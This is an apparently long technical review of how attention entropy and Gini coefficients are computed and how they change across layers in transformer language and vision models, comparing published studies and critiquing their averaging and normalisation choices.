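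If each of a head's 100 query tokens attends to only one of 100 image patches, and each to a different one, every row has an entropy of 0, the value for perfect concentration. The average of these rows is uniform, so its Gini coefficient is also 0, the value for perfectly even attention. The two results conflict only because the rows were averaged before the Gini coefficient was calculated. Calculating it for each row and then averaging would give 0.99.

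Averaging attention matrices over prompts before computing the entropy makes heads that attend by content look less focused than heads that attend by position. If a head always attends to the one name in a text, and the name occurs at a different position in each of 100 prompts, the entropy is 0 in every prompt, but the averaged row has an entropy of 4.61 nats. A head that always attends to the first token, as with an attention sink, has an entropy of 0 either way. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the entropy for each sample before they average.

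Even when researchers compute each row's entropy before averaging, the result depends on how they weight prompts of different lengths. Suppose a left-to-right model has a head that spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens, and a researcher runs it on nine prompts of 10 tokens and one of 1,000. Averaging within each prompt and then across prompts gives a mean entropy of 1.95 nats. Averaging all 1,090 rows together gives 5.55 nats, because the long prompt supplies over 90% of the rows.

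### Every position or only the last

Under a causal mask, the maximum entropy at position $i$ is $\ln i$. A head that attends perfectly evenly at every position of a 100-token text has an average entropy of

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \ln i = \frac{\ln (100!)}{100} \approx 3.64$$

and not $\ln 100 = 4.61$. For longer texts, the average stays about 1 nat below the maximum at the last position. The same behaviour in a model without a causal mask, such as BERT, gives the full 4.61. A comparison between the two kinds of model therefore starts with a difference of about 1 nat that has nothing to do with what the heads have learned.

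Converting the average entropy back into an effective number of tokens is also misleading. The exponential of 3.64 is 38, but the head attends to 50.5 tokens on average. The two figures differ because entropy is logarithmic, so the exponential of its average is the geometric mean of the token counts.

Using only the last position avoids short rows. Chen and colleagues do this because it saves computation and because the final token can gather information from the whole text before it. In their training sequences of 4,096 tokens, a causal head has about 8.4 million weights, of which only 4,096 are in the last row. *Integral Transformer* (2025), which proposes a less noisy form of attention, also uses only the last token of a continuation, on the grounds that this token attends to the most tokens and is the most meaningful to examine.

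Another argument for using the last position is that a left-to-right model predicts the next word from the vector there. But the last row isn't necessarily typical, even though it is the longest. If a head attends only to the previous token at 99 positions and spreads its attention evenly at the hundredth, its entropy is 4.61 at the last position and 0.05 on average. The result also depends on how the prompts end. If every prompt ends with a question mark, the layer curve describes how the model processes question marks. It leaves out all other positions, even though their vectors feed into the last one through later layers.

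*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* averages over the tokens of one section at a time, such as the question, the model's reasoning or its answer. This keeps the parts of a prompt separate without relying on a single token, though rows within a section still vary in length.

### Four ways to deal with length

Longer rows can have higher entropy even if a head's behaviour stays the same. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* finds that attention entropy rose in every tested model as it generated more text, and suggests that attention may broaden to take in more context. The paper's layer values go as high as 2.787, so they can't be normalised entropies, which never exceed 1. If it also used unnormalised entropy to measure the change during generation, longer rows could explain at least part of the rise.

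Li and colleagues define two versions of entropy besides the raw and normalised ones. Top-$k$ entropy keeps only the $k$ largest weights and rescales them to sum to one before applying the formula. Fixed-window entropy does the same with the first 256 visible positions. They use normalised entropy by default and compare tokens only within the same response, which limits the remaining effects of length and difficulty.

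The table gives all four for a uniform row, a row that attends equally to the ten most recent tokens, and a sink row with 70% of its weight on the first token. The number of visible tokens grows from 1,000 to 10,000, and $k$ is 10.

| Row | Raw | Normalised | Top-10 | First 256 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.91 → 9.21 | 1 → 1 | 2.30 → 2.30 | 5.55 → 5.55 |
| Ten most recent tokens | 2.30 → 2.30 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 2.30 → 2.30 | undefined |
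| Sink | 2.68 → 3.37 | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.03 → 0.004 | 0.87 → 0.12 |

As the text grows, the sink row becomes less concentrated by raw entropy and more concentrated by the other three. Top-10 entropy can't distinguish a uniform row from one that attends equally to ten tokens, because within each row the ten largest weights are equal. The fixed window contains none of the recent tokens. In a real model, softmax would leave tiny weights on the first 256 positions, and rescaling would turn them into a full attention distribution that gives almost no information about where the head attends.

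Li and colleagues found that low-entropy and high-entropy tokens remained clearly separate under all four versions. This supports their grouping of tokens within a response, but the versions could still give layer curves of different shapes.

Normalisation can't change the shape of a curve for the last position of a single prompt, because it divides every layer's value by the same number. But when entropies are averaged over many positions, normalisation can reverse the order of two layers. Suppose layer A has raw entropies of 2.0 at position 10 and 3.0 at position 1,000, and layer B has 1.0 and 4.5 at the same positions. Layer B has the higher raw average (2.75 against 2.50) but the lower normalised average (0.54 against 0.65). Normalisation gives early positions more influence because it divides their entropies by smaller numbers.

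Layers in the same model can also have rows of different lengths. In the models of Tokui and colleagues, most layers have a 512-token window. If every head attended evenly at position 10,000, the raw entropy would be 6.24 nats in the windowed layers and 9.21 in the others, while the normalised entropy would be 1 in every layer.

### Which tokens stay in the row

Researchers also decide whether to count the first token, or any other token with a special role. If they leave one out, they must rescale the other weights to sum to one, and the entropy of the rescaled weights is the $H_{\text{rest}}$ of the sink decomposition. The maximum entropy also falls from $\ln n$ to $\ln(n-1)$. If the excluded token is the first one, the first position of a causal model has no tokens left to attend to.

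Including the sink can change whether entropy falls across layers. If the sink's share grows from one layer to the next while $H_{\text{rest}}$ stays the same, entropy can fall with the sink included but stays flat without it.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez remove the classification token, which a vision transformer uses to collect information about the whole image. The token has no location, so they couldn't include it in their measure of attention distance. They then divide the entropy by $\ln 64$, the maximum for their 64 patches. Removing the token is sensible for studying attention between patches, but a patch that gives 95% of its attention to the token can have the same normalized entropy as one that gives it none.

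*LoopVL* similarly keeps only image tokens. In its entropy calculation, a query that gives 1% of its attention to the image counts as much as one that gives 90%. A drop in entropy therefore means that attention within the image became narrower, not that the model attended more to the image. In its Gini calculation, the rescaling happens after averaging, so the 90% query has 90 times the influence of the 1% query.

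### One name for different quantities

Two curves labelled "attention entropy" may not measure the same thing. In an appendix to *Value Residual Learning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the term for the entropy of the attention that tokens receive, which they compute after averaging the weight on each token over all query positions. If each of 100 positions attends only to itself, every row has an entropy of 0, but all tokens receive equal attention, so the entropy of received attention is 4.61. For a causal head that attends evenly, the average row entropy is 3.64 and the entropy of received attention is about 4.2, which is below 4.61 because more positions can attend to the early tokens.

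The formula in the appendix adds up the weights in each row instead of each column. Every row sums to 1, so the formula as printed would give the maximum entropy in every layer. The plotted values vary, which suggests that the actual calculation adds up the columns. The text also says that higher entropy means more clustering, although entropy is higher for more even distributions. The curves can't be used reliably until both points are settled.

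In *Demystify Self-Attention in Vision Transformers from a Semantic Perspective*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2022) rescale each row before taking what they describe as its information entropy. They subtract the smallest weight and divide by the range, so the weights run from 0 to 1 but no longer sum to 1. Their formula then sums the negative logarithms without multiplying each by its weight. If the logarithm applies directly to the rescaled weights, the result is infinite for every row because the smallest weight is now 0.

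Wu and colleagues interpret a larger value as attention to fewer patches, the opposite of ordinary entropy. This would make sense if their software added a small constant inside the logarithm, since each ignored patch would then add a large amount to the total, but they don't describe doing this. Restoring the missing weights doesn't give ordinary entropy either. The ten-token row becomes ten ones and 90 zeros, and since both $1 \ln 1$ and $0 \ln 0$ are 0, its value is 0, the same as for a single-token row.

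*Should We Attend More or Less?* averages the heads and then applies a second softmax to the averaged weights, a procedure that it attributes to earlier work on fairness by Attanasio and colleagues. The averaged weights already sum to one, so the second softmax isn't needed. It treats them as scores, and because they all lie between 0 and 1, the resulting distribution is always close to uniform. For a single-token row over 100 tokens, the token with all the weight gets a score of 1 and the others get 0. After the second softmax its weight is

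$$\frac{e}{e + 99} \approx 0.027$$

and each of the others has about 0.0098. The entropy is 4.60 nats instead of 0.

The next table compares these calculations on the four example rows. It also includes Rényi entropy of order 2, which *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* uses for its head entropies. The column for min-max rescaling includes the missing weights.

| Row | Shannon entropy | Order-2 entropy | After min-max rescaling | After a second softmax |
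|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.61 | 4.61 | undefined | 4.6052 |
| Single-token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5955 |
| Ten-token | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 | 4.6047 |
| Sink | 1.99 | 0.71 | 0 | 4.6013 |

The second softmax keeps these rows in the same order as Shannon entropy but compresses the range to less than 0.01 nats. *Should We Attend More or Less?* also sums the values across all layers. For a 12-layer model and a 100-token text, the total must lie between 55.15 and 55.26, whatever the attention weights are. This doesn't undermine the paper's fairness results, because the degree of sharpening or flattening was chosen by measuring fairness and accuracy, not entropy. However, the paper's entropy values can't be compared with those of papers that use the ordinary formula.

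*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) also sums over layers, after averaging ordinary entropies over heads and positions. Such a sum grows with the number of layers, so a deeper model can have a higher total even if its heads attend no more broadly.

### What a layer curve needs beside it

The choices in six of these studies differ enough that their values would not be comparable even for the same model and text:

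| Study | Heads | Query positions | Divided by the maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Entropy first | Last token | Yes |
| *Knowledge Entropy Decay* | Entropy first | All | No |
| Santiago Toledo and Martínez | Entropy first | All patches | Yes, without the classification token |
| Li and colleagues | Average first | Each response token | Yes |
| Sakai and colleagues | Average first | Current token | No |
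| *Should We Attend More or Less?* | Average first, then a second softmax | All | No |

To make a layer curve comparable with another, a paper should state:

- the model, the type of text, the number of prompts and their lengths;
- the exact formula, including the logarithm base, any rescaling of the weights and any division by a maximum;
- whether it averaged rows or entropies, in what order over heads, positions and prompts, and how much each prompt counted;
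- which query positions it used and how many tokens each could see, layer by layer if some layers have a shorter window;
- whether it kept the first token, other sinks and any learned sink score, and whether it rescaled the remaining weights;
- how widely the values vary across heads and prompts.

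## How entropy and Gini change with depth in measured models

The way entropy changes across layers differs between models, even when the same researchers measure them in the same way. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) measured the attention entropy of each layer in small open language models reading passages of English Wikipedia. Entropy fell steadily in OPT-1.3B. In Llama-3.2-1B it was low near the start, high in the middle and low again near the end. In GPT-2 it rose and fell, and finished high. All three are base models, trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions.

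Dangal and Shakya used passages of at least 50 characters, truncated at 512 tokens. They computed entropy in nats over all prior positions and averaged it over query positions and passages, without dividing by a maximum. For scale, a head that attended evenly at every position of a 512-token passage would average 5.25 nats. Since the protocol was the same for every model, the differences in shape must come mainly from the models.

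### Curves that fall

OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model from Meta, has the clearest downward curve. Its entropy falls from 3.91 nats at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 23, equivalent to going from about 50 equally weighted tokens to about two. Dangal and Shakya seem to number layers from 1, since they give a value for layer 12 of the 12-layer GPT-2. That would make layer 23 the second-to-last, so the lowest point may come just before the end. They describe the decline as monotonic and interpret it as gradual refinement, in which no layer resolves long-range dependencies alone.

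A growing attention sink could produce the same decline. If layer 1 had no sink and the attention outside the sink kept the same spread in every layer, a sink that received 89% of the weight by layer 23 would lower the total entropy to 0.79 nats.

OPT has a strong attention sink at the start of the text, which Dangal and Shakya found while measuring how attention weight declines with distance, averaged over all layers and heads. The weight declined fairly smoothly except at exactly 100 tokens, where OPT's average was 2.6 times its value at 5 tokens. They attribute the jump to sampled positions that coincided with the start of the text, and excluded that distance from their analysis.

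A falling entropy curve doesn't mean that attention becomes local. In the same measurements, the average attention weight fell by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in Llama-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT between 5 and 80 tokens back. OPT had the smallest drop, even though its entropy falls most steadily with depth.

Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, report two more falling entropy curves, from models they fine-tuned on grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, written as text. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers averaged raw entropy over heads and over the query positions in the new grid.

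In Qwen3-1.7B, entropy started between 4 and 4.4 nats and fell in the final layers. Qwen1.5-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. Its entropy started at about 5.5 to 6 nats, dropped quickly to between 2 and 3, and dropped again around layer 20. Attention in both models is narrower at the end than at the start, as it is in OPT, but most of the narrowing happens late in Qwen3-1.7B and early in Qwen1.5-MoE.

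These curves come from only two puzzles, one with small grids and one with large. The puzzles aren't typical, because Nishat and colleagues chose ones that all their models solved after training on large grids and failed after training on small ones. They warn that the small sample and the many other differences between the models rule out general conclusions about architecture. They also point out that lower entropy doesn't mean better reasoning. For example, Qwen3-1.7B's curves were nearly identical after the two kinds of training, although only the version trained on large grids solved the puzzles.

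### Curves that rise and fall

In the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, Dangal and Shakya found that attention entropy has a minimum of 0.91 nats at layer 3, a peak of 2.25 at layer 8 and another low of 1.02 at layer 14. The effective number of tokens rises from about 2.5 to 9.5, then falls to 2.8. They call the curve W-shaped and suggest that early layers combine neighbouring words into phrases while middle layers draw on the wider context.

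Changes in the sink's share of attention could also explain this curve. If the attention outside the sink had a constant entropy of 3.5 nats, sink shares of 86%, 55% and 84% at layers 3, 8 and 14 would reproduce all three values. The middle layers might therefore have a weaker sink rather than broader attention across the rest of the context.

Chen and colleagues found a similar shape in the same base model and in two Qwen3 base models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They describe three phases:

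- In the shallow layers, entropy drops sharply.
- In the middle layers, it rises gradually and then declines steadily.
- In the deep layers, it rises once more before a final decline.

The measurements cover 100 examples from each of 11 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge, programming, retrieval and questions about long texts. Average prompt length ranged from 78 tokens for one set of school mathematics problems to 3,760 for one of the long-text tasks. The three phases appeared on every benchmark in all three models. This consistency across formats and lengths makes it unlikely that the phases depend on one kind of prompt ending, which was a concern because the measurements use only the last token of each prompt.

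*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* provides a third set of measurements, but for a different version of the model. It uses Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has had further training to follow instructions. The researchers gave it questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and measured attention while it wrote its answers. The study lists the five layers with the lowest entropy and the five with the highest, so most of the curve can be pieced together:

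| Layer | Base model, Wikipedia passages (nats) | Instruct model, TruthfulQA answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.79 |
| 2 | – | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| 7 | – | 2.38 |
| 8 | 2.25 | 2.74 |
| 9 | – | 2.64 |
| 10 | – | 2.32 |
| 13 | – | 1.35 |
| 14 | 1.02 | 1.17 |
| 16 | – | 1.38 |

Both studies place entropy's early low at layer 3, its middle peak at layer 8 and its late low at layer 14. Layer 15 isn't among the instruct model's five layers with the lowest entropy, so its entropy must be above layer 16's 1.38. The instruct model's entropy therefore rises after layer 14 and falls again at the last layer, as Chen and colleagues describe for the base model.

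This curve has the same shape across different texts, query positions and normalisations, and in both the base model and the instruct model trained from it. Together, the three studies are better evidence for this shape than any one of them alone.

The absolute entropy values agree less well. If the TruthfulQA figures are also in nats, the instruct model's values are higher by 0.11, 0.49 and 0.15 at the three shared layers. Differences in row length could easily produce gaps of this size. The instruct model's attention entropy, averaged over all layers, rose from 1.45 in the first fifth of an answer to 2.12 in the last fifth. Its prompts averaged 46 tokens and its answers 360, so typical rows grew from about 80 tokens to about 370. Dividing each entropy by the maximum for its row length gives about 0.33 and 0.36, so normalisation removes most of the rise. The model version and the text also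 differ between the studies, and the published averages are not enough to separate the effects of these differences.

Chen and colleagues' normalised, last-token values can't be compared with either column, so only the shape carries over.

The studies' descriptions seem to disagree even where their numbers match. Dangal and Shakya describe Llama's attention as focused early, based on the low entropy at layer 3. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* describes early layers as tending to be more diffuse, citing layer 1, which has the highest entropy of all.

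Three studies also measured versions of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. Chen and colleagues found their three phases in the base model. The TruthfulQA study found the highest entropy, 3.15, at layer 2 and the lowest, 0.84, at layer 25. This fits the three phases, because entropy reaches its lowest point before the end and can still rise in the last layers. In the fine-tuned version that Nishat and colleagues measured, entropy started high and attention narrowed in the last layers, but they don't mention a rise in the middle.

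The puzzles may have changed the curve, since the query positions lie inside a grid and not in ordinary text. Fine-tuning may also have changed it. Or the difference may be mostly one of wording, because "decreasing entropy with depth" can describe a curve with a modest hump. In all three studies, though, this model's attention is broader in the early layers than in the late ones.

Entropy in Gemma-3-1B, a 26-layer model from Google, also peaks well after the start. In the TruthfulQA study, it was highest at layer 9 (3.05) and lowest at layer 18 (1.31).

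### Curves that end broad or start narrow

GPT-2 is the main exception to late narrowing. Dangal and Shakya report that its entropy oscillates and then reaches 2.32 nats at layer 12, its last. They call this terminal diffusion. That entropy equals an even spread over about ten tokens. It is close to the middle peak in Llama-3.2-1B and far below OPT's first layer, so GPT-2's last layer is broad only compared with the late layers of those two models.

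The older study of GPT-2 by Vig and Belinkov found that the average distance spanned by attention was greatest in the deepest layers. Heads in the first layers gave little attention to the first token, but across the whole model that token received more than half of the attention. The sink therefore grows after the first layers, which by itself would lower the entropy of later ones. If the last layer is broad even with the first token included, either its sink is fairly weak or its attention to other tokens is very widely spread. With a sink share of 57%, their model-wide average, a total entropy of 2.32 nats would require an entropy of 3.8 nats over the remaining tokens, equivalent to spreading attention equally over about 45 of them.

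Vig and Belinkov's entropies wouldn't be directly comparable with those of Dangal and Shakya, because Vig and Belinkov removed the first token and rescaled the other weights. They also left out every query token that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token, so that rescaling wouldn't give undue influence to the small remainder. In a layer with a strong sink, the average therefore describes only the minority of query tokens that give at least 10% of their attention to other tokens.

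They also found changes across layers that neither entropy nor the Gini coefficient can measure. The five heads that attended most to determiners, such as "the" and "a", were all in the first four layers, while the five that attended most to proper nouns were all in the last three. Attention matched grammatical relations best in the middle layers. Many heads in the first layers attended by position, regardless of the words there. Entropy and the Gini coefficient could therefore stay flat across layers even if what the layers attend to changes greatly.

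In the TruthfulQA study, the first of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's 28 layers had the lowest entropy (1.20) and layer 8 had the highest (2.45), contrary to the expectation that attention starts broad. In BERT, by contrast, some of the broadest heads are in the first layers, and the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is that model's broadest.

The levels of the DeepSeek and Qwen3-1.7B entropy curves aren't directly comparable, because DeepSeek's answers averaged 26 tokens and Qwen's 431, and shorter rows have a lower maximum entropy. The mean entropies are similar (1.90 for DeepSeek and 1.97 for Qwen), but dividing by the approximate maximum for rows of each length gives about 0.57 and 0.37, so DeepSeek's attention is more spread out relative to its maximum. The shape of DeepSeek's curve isn't affected, because row lengths are the same in every layer.

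### Gini curves in code models

In *Anchor Attention, Small Cache*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) plotted the Gini coefficient by layer for four code-writing models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters: CodeGPT, PolyCoder, CodeGen-2B and CodeLlama-7B. The texts came from three sets of short programming problems. They wanted to know whether the models could work with fewer stored keys and values, since storing these for every earlier token takes a lot of memory.

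In all four models, the first layer spread its attention fairly evenly and the later layers concentrated it. The change looks more like a single step after the first layer than a steady progression. The Gini coefficient was above 0.9 in most layers, and the two tokens with the most attention typically received 80% of it. Attention tended to be more concentrated in the larger models, and was most concentrated in CodeLlama-7B.

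The two figures together reveal something that neither shows alone. If two tokens held 80% of the weight and the others shared the rest equally, the Gini coefficient would be just under 0.8. To reach 0.9, the remaining 20% must be uneven too, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.5 or more. So in a typical later layer, attention outside the two heaviest tokens is probably far from uniform. (The estimate treats the two figures as if they described one row, although they are averages over many.)

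The flat part of a Gini curve can hide large changes because the coefficient is already close to its maximum. With 1,000 visible tokens, sharing the weight equally among ten of them instead of 100 raises the Gini coefficient only from 0.90 to 0.99, while entropy falls by 2.30 nats. Llama-3.2-1B's middle peak would nearly disappear on a Gini plot. If its heads shared their attention equally among 2.5 of 256 visible tokens at layer 3 and 9.5 at layer 8, the Gini coefficient would fall only from 0.99 to 0.96. The code models may therefore also have a rise and fall at Gini values above 0.9.

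Counting masked positions as visible tokens would raise the Gini coefficients, as it does for any left-to-right model. But it shrinks the gap between each row's coefficient and 1 by the same factor in every layer, so it couldn't create the contrast between the first layer and the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded which tokens received the most attention, leaving out the sinks at the start of the text. The line break ranked first in 91% of cases in CodeGen-2B and 78% in CodeLlama-7B, but only 32% in PolyCoder and 25% in CodeGPT. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models gather the content of each line at the line break in the first layer, and that later layers read it from there. This is reasonable, since after the first layer the vector at a line break can hold information about earlier tokens. However, line breaks can also be attention sinks, and attention counts alone don't show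 whether a line break holds a summary of the line or just absorbs spare attention.

Entropy and Gini curves can even imply opposite changes in focus, as they would if attention resembled the ten-token row in one layer and the sink row in the next. Testing for this in a real model requires computing both measures on the same rows and averaging them in the same order. The LoopVL study averages the two measures in different orders, so any disagreement between its curves could come from the averaging.

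### Which two layers to compare

The next table summarizes the curves. Its two middle columns give the values at the earliest and latest layers with available figures, with the layer number in brackets where it is known.

| Model and study | Measure and protocol | Early value | Late value | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, Dangal and Shakya | Entropy in nats, Wikipedia, averaged over positions | 3.91 (1) | 0.79 (23) | Falls steadily |
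| Llama-3.2-1B, Dangal and Shakya | Same | 0.91 (3) | 1.02 (14) | W-shaped, middle peak of 2.25 |
| GPT-2, Dangal and Shakya | Same | – | 2.32 (12) | Oscillates, ends broad |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, TruthfulQA study | Raw entropy, generated answers | 2.79 (1) | 1.38 (16) | W-shaped, middle peak of 2.74 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TruthfulQA study | Same | 3.15 (2) | 0.84 (25) | Highest early, lowest late |
| Gemma-3-1B, TruthfulQA study | Same | 3.05 (9) | 1.31 (18) | Peaks at layer 9, lowest at layer 18 |
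| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, TruthfulQA study | Same | 1.20 (1) | 2.45 (8) | Narrowest at the start |
| Two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.2-1B, Chen and colleagues | Normalised entropy, last token, 11 benchmarks | – | – | Three phases |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned, Nishat and colleagues | Entropy in nats, positions in the new grid, two puzzles | 4 to 4.4 | – | Falls in the final layers |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, fine-tuned, Nishat and colleagues | Same | 5.5 to 6 | Below 2 to 3 | Falls early and again near layer 20 |
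| Four code models, Zhang and colleagues | Gini, programming problems | Lower than in later layers | Mostly above 0.9 | One step after the first layer |

In most of these models, at least some late layers have narrower attention than the broadest early or middle layers. Only OPT clearly shows the stronger pattern of attention narrowing from layer to layer. OPT and both versions of Llama also contradict the general rule that later layers are more diffuse.

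When entropy rises and falls several times across the layers, the choice of endpoints can determine whether it appears to increase or decrease overall. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, entropy halves from 2.79 in the first layer to 1.38 in the last, but from two layers later, it rises from 1.02 to 1.38. In the base model, entropy is nearly the same at layer 3 (0.91) and layer 14 (1.02), so comparing only those two layers misses the peak between them. A straight line fitted to such a curve would also depend heavily on the first layer, which in several of these models behaves quite differently from the ones that follow.

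Individual heads can be far above or below their layer's average. In Qwen3-0.6B, Chen and colleagues found four heads whose normalised entropy stayed above 0.5 on all 11 benchmarks, three in layer 1 and one in layer 2. The heads that always stayed below 0.06 were in layers 4, 25 and 28, so a consistently narrow head can be only two layers above a consistently broad one. For a prompt of 3,000 tokens, 0.5 corresponds to about 55 equally weighted tokens and 0.06 to fewer than two.

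### Does the architecture fix the curve?

Chen and colleagues argue that attention entropy is an intrinsic property of a model's architecture. Their strongest evidence comes from comparing the two Qwen3 models head by head. Both have 28 layers of 16 heads, and their patterns of broad and narrow heads look very similar, even though one model's vectors are twice as long as the other's. Llama-3.2-1B, with 16 layers of 32 heads, has a different pattern. Chen and colleagues also trained a 16-layer model from scratch and found that entropy fell in every layer early in training, while the layers largely kept their order from broadest to narrowest.

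The Qwen comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and training, though. The two models belong to the same family, so they probably share much of their training data and methods as well as their layer and head counts. A better test would be to train one architecture on different datasets, or two architectures on the same dataset.

Nishat and colleagues ran something close to the first of these tests and got mixed results. Besides their other models, they fine-tuned T5Gemma, an encoder-decoder model, in which one stack of layers processes the input and another generates the output. They measured the cross-attention from the second stack to the input, using only the first output position. They kept only the weights on the new grid and rescaled them.

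After training on small grids, T5Gemma's entropy stayed between about 4.6 and 6.3 nats through most of the stack. After training on large grids, it fell sharply from the middle layers onwards and reached about 1 nat at the end. The architecture and the puzzles were the same, so the difference must come from the training data, apart from any random variation between training runs. The paper's summary describes this model's attention as remaining diffuse, which is true only after training on small grids. The same change of training data made little difference to the self-attention curves of Qwen3-1.7B.

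Santiago Toledo and Martínez found that changing only the training recipe made the early layers of vision transformers more concentrated. In the 16-layer model that Chen and colleagues trained, every head in the first layer kept a normalised entropy close to 1 throughout, so that layer attended almost evenly to the whole text. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct also has 16 layers and a related design, but its first layer has an entropy of about half the maximum for the rows in its answers. This comparison can't identify the cause, because the models also differ in head count, size and training, but it does rule out the number of layers as the sole explanation.

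Position encoding doesn't explain the shapes of the curves either. Llama rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, while OPT and GPT-2 both learn a separate vector for each position in the text. Yet OPT ends with its attention on about two tokens and GPT-2 on about ten.

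## The argument for progressive focusing

Some researchers see a fall in attention entropy across layers as a clue that a transformer rules out possible answers layer by layer, while others see it as a clue that the model gathers information from the whole text into a few tokens.

### Ruling out hypotheses

The elimination account began with small models and artificial tasks. Nobody knows how uncertain a perfect reader of ordinary text would be about the next word, so Agarwal, Dalal and Misra designed tasks for *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) in which Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the exact answer.

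One task uses a hidden one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The model sees some input–output pairs and must predict the output for a new input. Outputs that have already appeared can't be correct, and the others are equally likely. The correct uncertainty is therefore $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits before any pairs and 1 bit after 18 pairs, when two outputs remain. Each sequence uses a new matching from about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possibilities, so the model can't memorise the answers.

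On the matching task, a six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters reproduced the correct uncertainty with an average error of 0.003 bits. In a second task, a nine-layer transformer tracked a system that moves at random between five hidden states, each of which produces symbols with certain probabilities. Its average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences of its training length and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. Networks of similar size without attention or memory had errors of about 0.4 bits on this task and 1.85 bits on the matching task.

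Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages behind these results. In the first layer, the keys of different tokens point in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes them easy to tell apart. In the middle layers, queries align with fewer and fewer keys, which the researchers interpret as the hypotheses still consistent with the evidence. In the last layers, the value vectors encode the remaining uncertainty more precisely. Removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold in the matching task, so the computation depends on depth.

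A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), derives a reason why training would produce such heads. It finds a feedback loop between attention and value vectors like the one Varre and colleagues analysed. It also suggests that attention patterns often settle early in training, while value vectors keep improving.

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025), the same researchers looked for these signs in production language models. They reasoned that if attention integrates evidence, its entropy should fall with depth. They reported a fall of 85 to 90% in the small models and set a threshold of 30% for production models, which handle more varied text and often have designs that restrict attention.

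They chose 75 prompts from encyclopedia articles, news, fiction, code and general-knowledge questions, with equal numbers from five levels of next-token uncertainty. They computed each head's entropy before averaging, to avoid the effect of averaging different rows.

| Model | Keys and values | Fall in entropy, first to last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Separate for each head | 86% |
| Pythia-410M | Separate for each head | 82% |
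| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | Separate for each head | 51% |
| Pythia-12B | Separate for each head | No figure, non-monotone |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shared by 7 heads | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Shared by 4 heads | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Shared by 5 heads | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | Shared, with a sliding window | 20–30%, often non-monotone |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Compressed | 5% |

Five of the nine models pass the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues explain the differences mainly by architecture. They argue that focusing requires heads that can select freely from the whole text, and that heads that share keys and values can't specialise as sharply, while a sliding window hides distant tokens. They also blame the mixture-of-experts design, which one Mistral model uses, for fragmenting the updates. DeepSeek-V2-Lite compresses its keys and values into a small shared vector, which they think removes the capacity to focus.

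The figures only partly fit this explanation. Of the three models that share keys and values but have no sliding window, Qwen2.5-7B shares the most and has by far the largest fall. Its fall is even larger than that of DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which has no sharing. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that depth also matters, since Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28. That may be right, but the two models also differ in size and sharing, so comparing them can't establish that depth matters.

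Although the same company made both DeepSeek models, comparing them can't separate the effect of compression from that of a mixture-of-experts design. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap between 51% and 5% to compression alone, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has a mixture-of-experts design, which they blame for weak focusing in the Mistral family.

The sliding window is a doubtful explanation for Mistral too. It has no effect on prompts shorter than the window, and in longer prompts, information from outside the window can still reach a position through several layers. With a window of $w$ tokens, a position can draw on up to $L(w-1)+1$ tokens after $L$ layers, which is 2,045 tokens for four layers with a 512-token window.

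Agarwal and colleagues also say that the Mistral and DeepSeek results match their theory of training, in which attention provides a stable frame and value vectors supply the precision. But in these models, the value vectors keep the expected structure, while the narrowing of attention is weak or missing. The researchers make the results fit by counting the value vectors as part of the frame. The theory also describes changes during training, which needn't match changes from layer to layer in a finished model.

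They reasonably argue that progressive focusing may be one way to carry out Bayesian updating but not the only one, so a flat curve doesn't show that a model has failed to update. By the same reasoning, a falling curve doesn't show that a model has eliminated hypotheses unless other causes of the fall are unlikely.

### Gathering information into a few tokens

The argument for progressive focusing comes from attempts to save memory, because the stored keys and values of a long text can take up more space than the model itself. In *PyramidKV*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed storing fewer of them in upper layers, based on a pattern they named pyramidal information funneling.

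They describe attention in the lowest layer as spread almost evenly over the text. In the middle layers, it stays mostly within the same document, and in the upper layers, it falls overwhelmingly on a few tokens. They infer that by then the model has collected the essential information into those tokens.

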